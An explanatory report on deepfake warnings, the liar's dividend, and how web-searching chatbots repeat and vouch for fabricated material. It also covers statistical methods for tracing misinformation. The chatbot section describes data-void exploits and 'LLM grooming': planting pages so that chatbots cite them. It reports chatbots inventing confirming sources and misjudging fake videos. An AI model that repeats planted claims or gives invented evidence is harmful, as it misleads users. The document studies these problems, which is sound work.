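In the second experiment, the average rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with one and −0.29 in the control group, so the warning removed about 60 percent of the video's effect. The warned group still differed from the control group by 0.60 standard deviations, a moderate effect, compared with 0.96 in the first experiment. Disbelief in the warning does not explain this, because 28 of the 52 warned participants in the first experiment who agreed that the video was fake still relied on what Carter said in it to conclude that he was guilty. In the third experiment, which used an AI-generated vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat, half of the warned participants who recognised the fake did the same.

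Real news might produce a smaller effect, because Carter was invented for the experiment and a participant could reasonably have guessed that the story's author meant him to be guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule out such explanations. The groups in the second experiment were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake video of a witness naming a local politician as the driver. A warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but warned participants still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video did. The warning accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in guilt scores in the first experiment and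 6 percent in the second, setting aside variation explained by the other factors the researchers varied (partial eta squared).

In the second experiment, a narrator introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Even together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the effect the video had with the doctor and no warning. Labels on social media may do less, because participants saw the warning by itself for at least five seconds.

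In all these experiments the warning came before the video, whereas a newsroom's correction comes afterwards. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, tested fact-checks that followed the video. They surveyed more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults three times within a week in 2021. Some watched a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, or of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, attacking immigrants. According to Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, participants found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine speeches, and the fact-checks reduced belief further but did not restore the politicians' reputations. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, but a second viewing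 made it worse among the Americans, and in a real campaign people might keep coming across the clip.

### Real evidence dismissed as fake

People also reject genuine recordings. WITNESS (2026), a human-rights organisation that runs a rapid-response service for suspected deepfakes, says that about a third of the cases it receives are authentic media that politicians or confused viewers have called AI-generated. People send it only the cases they find doubtful, so the share among all videos online must be far lower. In one case, a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana claimed that an authentic recording of his campaign speech had been doctored.

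The candidate was seeking the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the original remark and others read a transcript.

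Both versions of the claim worked against text, raising support for the politician by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations across four experiments. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. The claims failed against video in three of four tests. The exception came just after the November 2022 elections, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

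The politicians' mention of misinformation may not matter much, because in a separate comparison it did not work significantly better than a plain denial. Politicians may therefore have had much the same benefit long before deepfakes.

The difference between text and video may not have lasted either. Schiff and colleagues had expected video to hold up better because people think it is harder to fake. But 22 percent of the participants in February 2021 had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 8 percent in a similar experiment in November 2022, and convincing AI video has since become far easier to make. Other experiments suggest that genuine video is vulnerable to false accusations. Clark and Lewandowsky also showed people a genuine recording of an actor playing Carter. Participants rated Carter's guilt at 2.18 on average without a warning and 1.29 when the recording was falsely labelled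 a deepfake. Marquart, a communication researcher at the University of Copenhagen, helped to run an experiment in which accusations of misinformation made an authentic video less credible for three days, although participants' views on policy did not change. A politician accused of wrongdoing would probably persuade fewer people than a neutral-looking warning does, because he has an obvious reason to lie.

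In Tehran in June 2025, people dismissed real images even though no politician had been accused of anything. Factnameh's *The First AI War* describes what the Iranian fact-checking organisation, which is based in Canada, saw after the Israeli strikes of 13 June. Its staff had expected old pictures to circulate as new ones, but some people instead claimed that a real photograph of a corpse in the rubble in Tehran came from Syria. Many others later dismissed an authentic video of a strike on a busy Tehran street, which threw cars into the air, as AI-generated regime propaganda. They had some reason for suspicion, because Iranian state-affiliated media had published AI-generated footage of a ruined Tel Aviv, and the regime's fakes had made it harder for people in Tehran to prove what had happened to them.

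### The enhanced picture of Alex Pretti

Some images are partly real and partly invented. On 24 January 2026, immigration officers in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old nurse. Somebody used Google's AI tool Gemini to alter a frame from a genuine but very blurry video of the moments before his death, apparently to sharpen it, and the resulting picture was widely shared. A model cannot recover details that the camera never recorded, so it generates plausible ones.

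Videos of the scene show Pretti holding a phone, but in the sharpened picture the object looked like a handgun. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) reports that a retired general, Raymond Thomas, shared the picture in response to statements from the Trump administration. The Department of Homeland Security had said that Pretti approached officers with a handgun. He did have one in a holster, but an officer had taken it before the moment shown in the picture, according to *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti* (Thompson, 2026). Thompson compared the picture with the original frame and found that the AI had also added a wedding ring and left a kneeling officer without a head.

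People who condemned the shooting used the picture too. Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the Senate floor while calling on the administration to take responsibility. His office later told AFP that staff had not realised the image had been "slightly edited" (*'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate*, 2026). That was an understatement, since the edit had made a phone look like a weapon.

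Calling such a picture AI-altered is correct, but someone who hears only that it is fake may conclude that the scene never happened. Thompson avoided this by publishing the blurry original beside the altered version. AFP's fact-checkers took similar care with a sharpened picture of an American pilot who had parachuted into Kuwait in March 2026. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick report in *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* that the picture showed the pilot with only four fingers on each hand. But the fact-checkers also found a blurry, apparently genuine version on Telegram, and satellite images confirmed the location.

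### Whether open corrections cost trust

Corrections can reduce a news outlet's credibility, although journalists have long regarded them as essential to it. For *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2024) showed 2,862 people a simulated Twitter feed with a false tweet attributed to the Canadian broadcaster CBC (Nieman Lab, 2023). Some participants then saw CBC retract the story, while others saw a third party question it, saw both, or saw neither. The retraction improved the accuracy of people's beliefs more than the third party's criticism did. It also lowered their trust in CBC, but this loss was small compared with the gain in accuracy.

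This is a poor argument for staying silent, because silence protects an outlet only if nobody else finds the mistake. According to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026), the American news channel MS NOW took an AI-enhanced portrait of Pretti (not the shooting frame) from the internet and used it without realising that someone had edited it. TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Mocks AI-Altered Alex Pretti Image Accidentally Aired by MS NOW* reports that the channel added an editor's note to its YouTube video only after X users had noticed. A correction also has to be honest. ZDF gave changing explanations for its Sora clip. According to Factnameh, Iranian state television blamed a "Zionist psychological operation" when it withdrew its claim that Iran had shot down Israeli F-35 jets.

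Each exposed fake may also teach people to distrust all footage. The evidence for this is strongest for general warnings. In *Echoes of Doubt*, an experiment with 897 Canadian adults, participants watched videos about what ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce. They then judged more news to be false but became no better at telling true stories from false ones. Similarly, Clark and Lewandowsky found that reminding people deepfakes exist lowered guilt ratings for the genuine Carter video from 2.18 to 1.49. By contrast, Schiff and colleagues found that a politician's single false claim of misinformation did not lower trust in the media compared with saying nothing.

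Lower trust does not always drive readers away. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to show randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. These readers' trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations. Yet their daily visits to its site rose by 2.5 percent immediately afterward, and five months later subscriber retention was 1.1 percent higher, which cut the cancellation rate by about a third. The researchers suggest that a reliable source becomes more valuable when fakes are common. However, the newspaper was not admitting that it had published a fake, so ZDF could not count on the same response.

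An outlet that publishes a fake should therefore correct it openly and say exactly what was false and what was real, instead of telling readers to doubt everything. It should also explain what happened, if it knows, so that the false story is no longer the only one available. None of the deepfake experiments above tested adding such an explanation. Community Notes on X did something similar for the Carney deepfake by giving people the original tariff speech, but a note on X could not reach people who heard the claim from an influencer on TikTok.

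## How chatbots repeat and vouch for fabricated material

A TikTok viewer who heard that Mark Carney would phase out older cars was unlikely to see AFP's correction, but could have asked a chatbot whether the story was true. The reply would have looked like a second opinion, but when a story has just been invented, a chatbot may be summarising the sites that made it up.

### From a question to a cited answer

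A chatbot connected to the web first turns the user's question into one or more search queries. The system then selects some of the pages the search engine returns, and the language model writes a summary with links. This can take several rounds, most of which the user never sees. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, distinguish three ways a page can reach the answer: the chatbot can cite it, use its content without a link, or list the link without using the content.

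A fabricated site gets into a chatbot's answer if the search engine finds it and the chatbot then picks it over the other results. The second step is easy in what researchers call a data void, a search for which little or no reliable material exists. Searches about a newly invented claim start out as data voids. When Storm-1516's copy of the *Daily Express* ran its story about Friedrich Merz's airport accident, no honest publication had covered the accident because it never happened. Until a fact-checker took an interest, anyone searching for the details could find only the operation's own pages and posts.

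BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed how little effort it takes to get chatbots to repeat a fabricated claim. He put a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, and ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then presented him as a champion, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Hardly anyone had ever searched for the subject, so his page had no competition. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain points out that a search engine would have sent readers to his website, where they might have suspected him of bias. A chatbot's answer makes that possible bias much easier to miss.

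Guerra and colleagues tested this more systematically. They chose 56 topics with little coverage on the web, published one page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted pages turned up in 31 percent of 504 answers, and the chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8 percent of the planted content they cited or used. The overall rate depends partly on where the researchers put their pages. Fifteen were on new sites that nobody had submitted to a search engine, and none of those appeared in the answers. Each question used the planted term or premise, so the results apply to people who have already heard the claim, for example on X.

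The planted page appeared most often in answers about breaking news, probably because search engines favour recent pages and reporters have not yet published anything on those topics. Wording a question sceptically made little difference. The page appeared in 28 percent of answers to sceptical questions and 34 percent of answers to enthusiastic ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The dispute over LLM grooming

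LLM grooming means publishing false material in bulk so that chatbots will repeat it, either because developers collect it as training data or because a chatbot's search finds it. The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The next month, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers.

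Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 the same 13 questions, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, and five were about obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. The obscure questions produced 20 of those citations and NewsGuard's produced 14, though none came from NewsGuard's question about whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social (appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*). Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because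 they lacked better sources, and they find little evidence of successful grooming.

Their results count more against grooming through training data than against grooming through search results. If the models had absorbed the network's claims in training, they would probably have repeated some of them on well-covered subjects too. But flooding the web to influence searches works best where nobody else has written anything, so this form of grooming and the data void explanation both predict Pravda citations on obscure subjects. The two explanations are also compatible, because a data void is a gap in what the web contains, and a deliberate grooming operation that invents a claim creates that gap and fills it at the same time.

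Only four of the 21 false answers in the study cited a Pravda link in support, so the other 17 must have come from something else. Gemini produced 14 of the false answers, while Copilot supplied nearly all the Pravda links. The chatbots may have drawn on other websites or made things up, which the researchers could not rule out.

Some developers have acted before the dispute is settled. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how a multilingual model's developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data. This protects against the first kind of grooming but not against pages that a chatbot finds by searching.

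### What the audits measured

NewsGuard regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. One question, quoted by The Decoder, was whether the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep", a claim spread by Storm-1516. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Over the same year, as the chatbots gained web search, the share of questions they failed to answer fell from 31 percent to zero.

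That headline leaves out an improvement in debunking. NewsGuard sorts every response into debunks, non-responses and misinformation, so debunks must have risen from 51 to 65 percent. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26 to 35 percent, which is a clear deterioration but much less than a doubling.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for 11 chatbots at just over 28 percent in January 2026. The newest audit is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In mid-July, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, asking one neutral question about each and one that assumed it was true. About three quarters of the answers debunked the claim. For example, all six corrected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia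 had in fact shelled.

| Audit | Material | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda network claims, 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, 4 chatbots | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news, 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims in the news, 11 chatbots | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
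| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions, 6 chatbots | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |

These figures do not show a steady trend, because the audits used different claims and scored the answers differently. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts as misinformation any answer that repeats a false claim with only a caveat. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard's March audit went further and also counted some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, which makes the 33 percent figure hard to check.

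One of Meta AI's answers in the NPR test shows why caveats are hard to score. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video impersonating the magazine, and the chatbot repeated the false attribution. The answer noted that no official confirmation could be found, but only in its sixth paragraph. NPR did not count this as a debunk, which seems right, since many readers would have stopped before then.

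The way auditors word their questions can matter even more. In some of its tests, NewsGuard poses as a would-be propagandist and asks, for example, for a radio script that presents the falsehood as true. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested the voice versions of ChatGPT and Gemini with neutral questions, leading questions and propagandist's requests. The chatbots produced false claims in 27 of 120 tests. Nineteen of these were responses to the 40 propagandist's requests, and eight were responses to the 80 neutral and leading questions, a rate of 10 percent. An overall average is therefore a poor measure of the risk to someone who just wants to know whether a story is true.

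Audits of general accuracy count factual errors whether or not they involve material that an operation planted. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

NPR also checked the first page of results from four search engines, which left false claims unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the ordinary links. They varied a lot by company, with Google's debunking most of the claims and Microsoft Bing's failing to debunk most. Google objected that questions like these are rare in normal use. All the questions were in English, and NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models answered more favourably about China's government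 when researchers asked in Chinese.

### Whether a fact-check changes the answer

If missing sources cause the errors, publishing a good source should correct them. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) has tested this since February by questioning Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before it publishes a fact-check and again afterwards. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model had treated a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, and all three answered correctly after the fact-check was published.

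However, two Gemini models still described an AI-generated picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as real, although Grok and a third Gemini model had used Full Fact's article to correct themselves. Grok also stopped repeating a false claim about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but wrongly added that he was not the mayor. Chatbots therefore make some mistakes because they lack a source, but they can also be wrong when the correct answer is easy to find.

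Full Fact lists the 39 errors but not the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer channel and supplied links to social media posts instead of the image and video files.

### Asking a chatbot whether a video is real

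In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) used Sora to make 20 videos of false claims, then removed the visible watermarks with a free online tool. They uploaded each video to three chatbots and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated".

| Chatbot | Missed without the watermark | Missed with the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% (38 of 40) | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% (37 of 40) | 7.5% |
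| Gemini | 78% (31 of 40) | 0% |

These figures include the cases in which a chatbot declined to answer. One of the watermarked videos illustrated a false claim that Pakistan had transferred fighter jets to Iran. Grok's answer described the video as apparently "a news segment from Sora News", an outlet that does not exist. It treated the watermark, which should have exposed the video as AI-generated, as the name of a news source.

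Some answers also supplied false supporting evidence. Asked about a fabricated clip of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old, ChatGPT and Gemini said that news sources confirmed the incident or were consistent with it, and placed it at the Mexican border. In Full Fact's trial, ChatGPT attributed a video of a fire in Glasgow to an Israeli news outlet and gave it a date in October 2024 and a location on a street in Tel Aviv. A careful reader might take such details as proof that the chatbot had checked.

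The Sora test included only fake videos, so a chatbot that called everything AI-generated would have had a perfect score. Calling real footage fake would be harmful, given how readily people already dismiss genuine footage from wars. Full Fact found one case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro described real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, both before and after the fact-check.

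Gemini did much better with images from Google's own generator, Nano Banana Pro. It correctly identified all five that Chomnalez and Marchl tried, even after they had removed the visible watermarks. Google also puts a hidden watermark, SynthID, in these images, and Gemini can check for it. Five images are very few, but the result is plausible because the check looks for a known signal, regardless of how realistic the picture is. The check does not work on Sora's videos. Gemini had earlier described a fake photograph of protests in Pakistan-administered Kashmir in October 2025 as genuine, although a Google model had made it, according to an AFP report carried by RNZ (2025). The check may not have been available yet.

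In The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a reporter uploaded a Sora video with its Content Credentials (a record of the file's origin) intact, and ChatGPT replied that the video contained none.

There is little evidence that later models are better at this. The January test presumably used GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released later, still treated a fake picture of Earth seen from a moon crater as real in Full Fact's trial. A stronger model may well be better at finding fact-checks of a clip, but that helps only after someone has written one.

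### A summary that became a quotation

Reporters can also bring text from an AI tool into the news. On 14 April 2026, *The New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". The remark was an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had presented as a quotation. It appeared on page A7 and stayed online until 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The newspaper then replaced it with words from a speech Poilievre gave in April. In an editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the newspaper admitted that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned".

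This was an accident, and the summary may have fairly described Poilievre's views. But the newspaper gave readers good reason to believe he had said those words. For 17 days, a chatbot searching for his opinion of the defectors could also have found the quotation in the *Times* and cited it accurately.

### Better sources

One remedy is to rank pages by the reliability of their source as well as by how closely they match the question. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that this made a system retrieve fewer planted low-credibility pages from a collection of 120 health documents. But each document was labelled with its source type, and a fake *Daily Express* page is designed to be labelled as the real newspaper. Ranking by reliability would also have favoured the false Poilievre quotation.

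Telling a model to prefer good sources has a limited effect. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The tests took place shortly before Iceland's referendum on resuming accession talks. When the service searched the open web, experts objected to at least one source in 65 of 187 reviewed answers (35 percent). In a separate test, adding a list of trusted domains to the instructions raised those domains' share of citations from 12 to only 21 percent.

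When the service could use only the university's own vetted articles, experts flagged far fewer sources, and only for being out of date. But the articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and often didn't cover current questions.

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa+ repeated none of the false claims in 60 tests by Blachez and colleagues. Amazon says the assistant draws on partners including the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 local newspapers. It has other safeguards too, so these sources may not fully explain the result.

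DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, measured a much larger effect. They asked 15 models to predict how the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated more than 6,000 claims on its six-point scale, and scored them by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights every rating equally. Web search brought moderate gains, while summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised scores by 233 percent on average. The best setup reached 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. But the summaries included PolitiFact's ratings, so a model mainly had to find the right summary and copy its rating. A library of fact-checks would be very useful against falsehoods that people keep repeating, but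 it could not have helped on the first day of the Cartier story.

### Admitting what is missing

On that first day, an honest answer would have been that the only evidence was an anonymous video. ChatGPT came close to this in the NPR test. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, it replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. This is more useful than a refusal because the reader learns why to be careful. The warning also has to come early in the answer, which Meta AI's caveat about *Le Point* did not.

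Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines could pass a warning to the chatbot when a query falls into a data void. Search engines already show users such warnings, though inconsistently.

Declining to answer some questions makes a chatbot's other answers more reliable, at least on general factual questions. On a Google benchmark, GPT-5 declined 13 percent of the questions and got 64.3 percent of the rest right, for an overall score of 55.7 percent, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. But it might have got some of the skipped questions right. NewsGuard's audits suggest a similar trade-off, since chatbots that stopped declining produced both more debunks and more falsehoods.

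A chatbot should decline to judge whether a picture or video is authentic unless it has run a detector that works on that kind of file. An OpenAI spokesman acknowledged to Chomnalez and Marchl that ChatGPT cannot tell whether AI made a picture or video. Yet ChatGPT disclosed this limitation in only 2.5 percent of the Sora tests, compared with 10 percent for Gemini and 13 percent for Grok. A chatbot without a detector can point out a visible watermark and report whether an independent source has confirmed the event. A chatbot with a detector should explain what a negative result means, because Google's check for its own watermark will never flag a Sora video.

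## How researchers trace the path and how often it is completed

Linvill and Warren reconstructed the Cartier story by hand, post by post. That works for one story, but it cannot show how often fabricated material gets from an anonymous account to a mainstream audience. To estimate that, researchers have to follow thousands of items, including the many that never spread. They also have to recognise the same item in different places and judge whether an earlier appearance led to a later one or merely came first.

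### Matching links, pictures and claims

Links are the easiest items to match. If a tweet and a Reddit comment contain the same web address, they almost certainly refer to the same article, and a program can compare millions of addresses quickly. But people often share stories without linking to them. Megatron's post about the Cartier story credited *The Nation* in words, so a search for links might well have missed it.

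To trace pictures, researchers use a fingerprint called a perceptual hash. It records the broad pattern of light and dark, typically as a string of 64 ones and zeros, so the hashes of the same photograph at different sizes will differ in only a few places. An ordinary checksum, by contrast, changes completely if a single pixel changes. A program counts the differences between hashes and groups the near-copies. This method can miss copies that have been heavily cropped or mirrored. It can also fail to group generated images of the same imaginary scene, because an image generator makes a new picture each time someone asks.

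Text is harder to trace, because a search for identical phrases misses paraphrases and translations. Many researchers now have a language model turn each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. They compare the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and around 0 for unrelated ones, and choose a cut-off for counting two passages as a match. Hanley and Durumeric (2024), in *Partial Mobilization*, had an evaluator check random pairs of passages from Russian news sites and Telegram channels. At a similarity of about 0.7, 85 percent of the English pairs shared a topic, but only 49 percent of the Russian pairs did. At 0.8 the figures were 99 and 89 percent, so they used 0.8. The Russian figures are less certain because the evaluator did not speak Russian and relied on Google Translate.

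A program that matches articles by topic could count an article debunking the Cartier story as further spread, because both are about the same thing. Waight, Messing and colleagues (2025) tried to match claims instead, in *Quantifying Narrative Similarity Across Languages*. They tested this on Russia's false allegation in March 2022 that Ukraine was running an American-funded biological weapons programme. They had 3,491 articles on the subject, and comparing each with every other meant comparing more than six million pairs.

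Waight and colleagues first had GPT-4o summarise each article in English and list its claims and subjects. A cheaper program then discarded about 99 percent of the six million article pairs as too dissimilar, and GPT-4o judged whether the articles in each of the remaining 64,677 pairs made mostly the same claims about the same subjects. This last step cost about $250, compared with an estimated $23,000 for all the pairs. The researchers stress that even a correct match does not show that one article influenced the other, because both may be quoting the same official.

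### How a Hawkes process estimates influence

The main statistical tool for this second problem is the Hawkes process, which seismologists also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. It treats each post as something that can set off further posts, in its own community and elsewhere. The expected number of posts in community B during any short period is

background rate of B + the sum, over all earlier posts everywhere, of *W* × *G*.

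The background rate covers posts that people would have made anyway, for example after reading the original article. The weight *W* is the number of posts in community B that one post in community A is expected to cause directly. *G* is the share of that effect that occurs at a given delay. If *W* is 0.5 and 40 percent of the effect comes in the first hour, one post in A adds 0.2 to the number expected in B during that hour. Posts don't show what prompted them, so the software estimates the weights and background rates that best explain the timing of all the posts together.

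Suppose that over a month a small forum has 100 posts about a false story and a large social network has 2,000. These are invented numbers, as are the weights in this table:

| Further posts directly caused | By one forum post | By one network post |
|---|---|---|
| In the forum | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| In the network | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The forum's 100 posts caused 100 × 0.5 = 50 posts in the network, or 2.5 percent of the network's total. The network's 2,000 posts caused 2,000 × 0.02 = 40 posts in the forum, or 40 percent of the forum's total. The network therefore has far more influence when measured by share of posts, but the forum has more influence per post, since one forum post causes 25 times as many posts in the network as one network post causes in the forum.

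By the same numbers, removing the forum would have cut the network's 2,000 posts by only about 71, leaving more than 96 percent of the discussion. The network's own posts caused 600 of the 2,000 and the forum caused 50, which leaves 1,350 from the background. Without the forum, the network would have had 1,350 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 1,929 posts. The loss is larger than 50 because the 50 posts the forum caused went on to cause others.

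Real communities can differ in the same way. Zannettou and others tracked 160 million images with perceptual hashes for *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (2018). They found that 4chan's Politically Incorrect board (/pol/) had a large influence because it posted so many memes, while The_Donald, a Reddit community of Donald Trump's supporters, was the most efficient at getting its memes posted elsewhere.

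### The Web Centipede

In the founding study in this field, *The Web Centipede* (2017), Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues searched social media posts for links to 45 mainstream and 54 "alternative" news sites. Their data covered the eight months around the 2016 American election and included about 587 million tweets, 42 million 4chan posts and several hundred million Reddit posts and comments.

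Of the alternative-news links, 82 percent appeared on only one of the three platforms studied (Twitter, /pol/ and six Reddit communities). The published counts imply that about 3 percent appeared on all three, though the true share was probably higher because the Twitter data were a 1 percent sample of tweets.

The researchers fitted Hawkes models only to links that had reached all three platforms, including 2,136 links to alternative sites. For these links, they estimated that The_Donald caused 2.72 percent of the alternative-news posts on Twitter and that /pol/ caused another 1.96 percent. Twitter had the largest total influence on most of the other communities. The differences in influence per post were much smaller than in the invented example. An alternative-news post on The_Donald caused an average of 0.080 tweets, while a tweet caused an average of 0.058 posts on The_Donald.

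The model attributes more than 95 percent of the alternative-news tweets to sources other than the two fringe communities, so Zannettou and colleagues go too far when they write that the communities' impact "cannot be overstated". The two communities were influential for their size. But of the alternative-news links that reached all three platforms, only 12 percent appeared first on /pol/, while 51 percent appeared first in the Reddit communities.

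Breitbart, a well-known partisan outlet, accounted for roughly half of the alternative-news links on each platform, so the study mostly measures how partisan news spreads. The label "alternative" does not mean that the news is false or obscure. Gaps in the Twitter data, including one covering election day, affected 37 percent of the links the researchers had meant to model. They dropped the 10 percent of links with the shortest lifespans, where a gap would matter most.

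### Russian outlets and Telegram

Hanley and Durumeric applied the same kind of model to the meaning of texts instead of the links in them. They collected 215,359 articles from 16 Russian outlets and 2.48 million messages from 732 Telegram channels, all from January to September 2022, and grouped them into nearly 30,000 topics. About 33 percent of the topics on Telegram had appeared on the outlets' websites first, while 14 percent of the websites' topics had appeared on Telegram first. Topics moved in both directions, but more often from the established outlets to the channels.

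Their results also show why covering a topic first is weak evidence of influence. At the news site ura.news, 25.6 percent of the content covered topics that had appeared earlier on Telegram, but the Hawkes model attributed only 2.3 percent of the site's content to Telegram. ura.news may simply have covered many of the same events a day later. At ukraina.ru, the corresponding figures were close, at 27.9 and 26.7 percent.

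The researchers chose the Telegram channels because the 16 outlets had linked to them, so some exchange was likely from the start. They knew only the date of each article, not the hour, so they had to work in whole days. A model that works in days could not have shown the order in which the African sites ran the Cartier story, because they published it within hours of each other.

Hanley later extended this work to English-language news with Okabe and Durumeric, in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives across Trustworthy and Worrisome Websites* (2025). They followed about 146,000 stories over 18 months across more than 4,000 sites, from reliable to unreliable. They also used a model to classify each site's attitude towards the people and things in a story, which helps to separate outlets that promote a claim from those that criticise it. To infer which sites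 had followed which, they replaced the Hawkes process with the NETINF algorithm, which searches for the network of connections that best explains the order in which sites took up many stories.

### Common causes and missing platforms

All these methods can mistake a common cause for influence. When a big event happens, reporters and forum users write about it independently, and the slower ones seem to be following the faster ones. *Stochastics of News Article Propagation* (Wang, Madugula and Thavamani, 2026), a university course project, shows how badly this can affect a simple model of 2,702 articles about the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas. An ordinary Hawkes process with a constant background rate predicted about 11 articles on the first day, but there were 489. Adding a term for the shock of the event itself corrected most of this error. It also raised the estimate of how many articles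 each article set off the next day from 0.61 to 0.72, so the estimated influence depends partly on how researchers model outside events.

If one operator distributes a text to several accounts and they post it an hour apart, the model may show the first account influencing the others, even though the operator is the common cause of all the posts. For example, the accounts that posted Fish Food's batch of comments could look like a small cascade, although all the texts came from one user.

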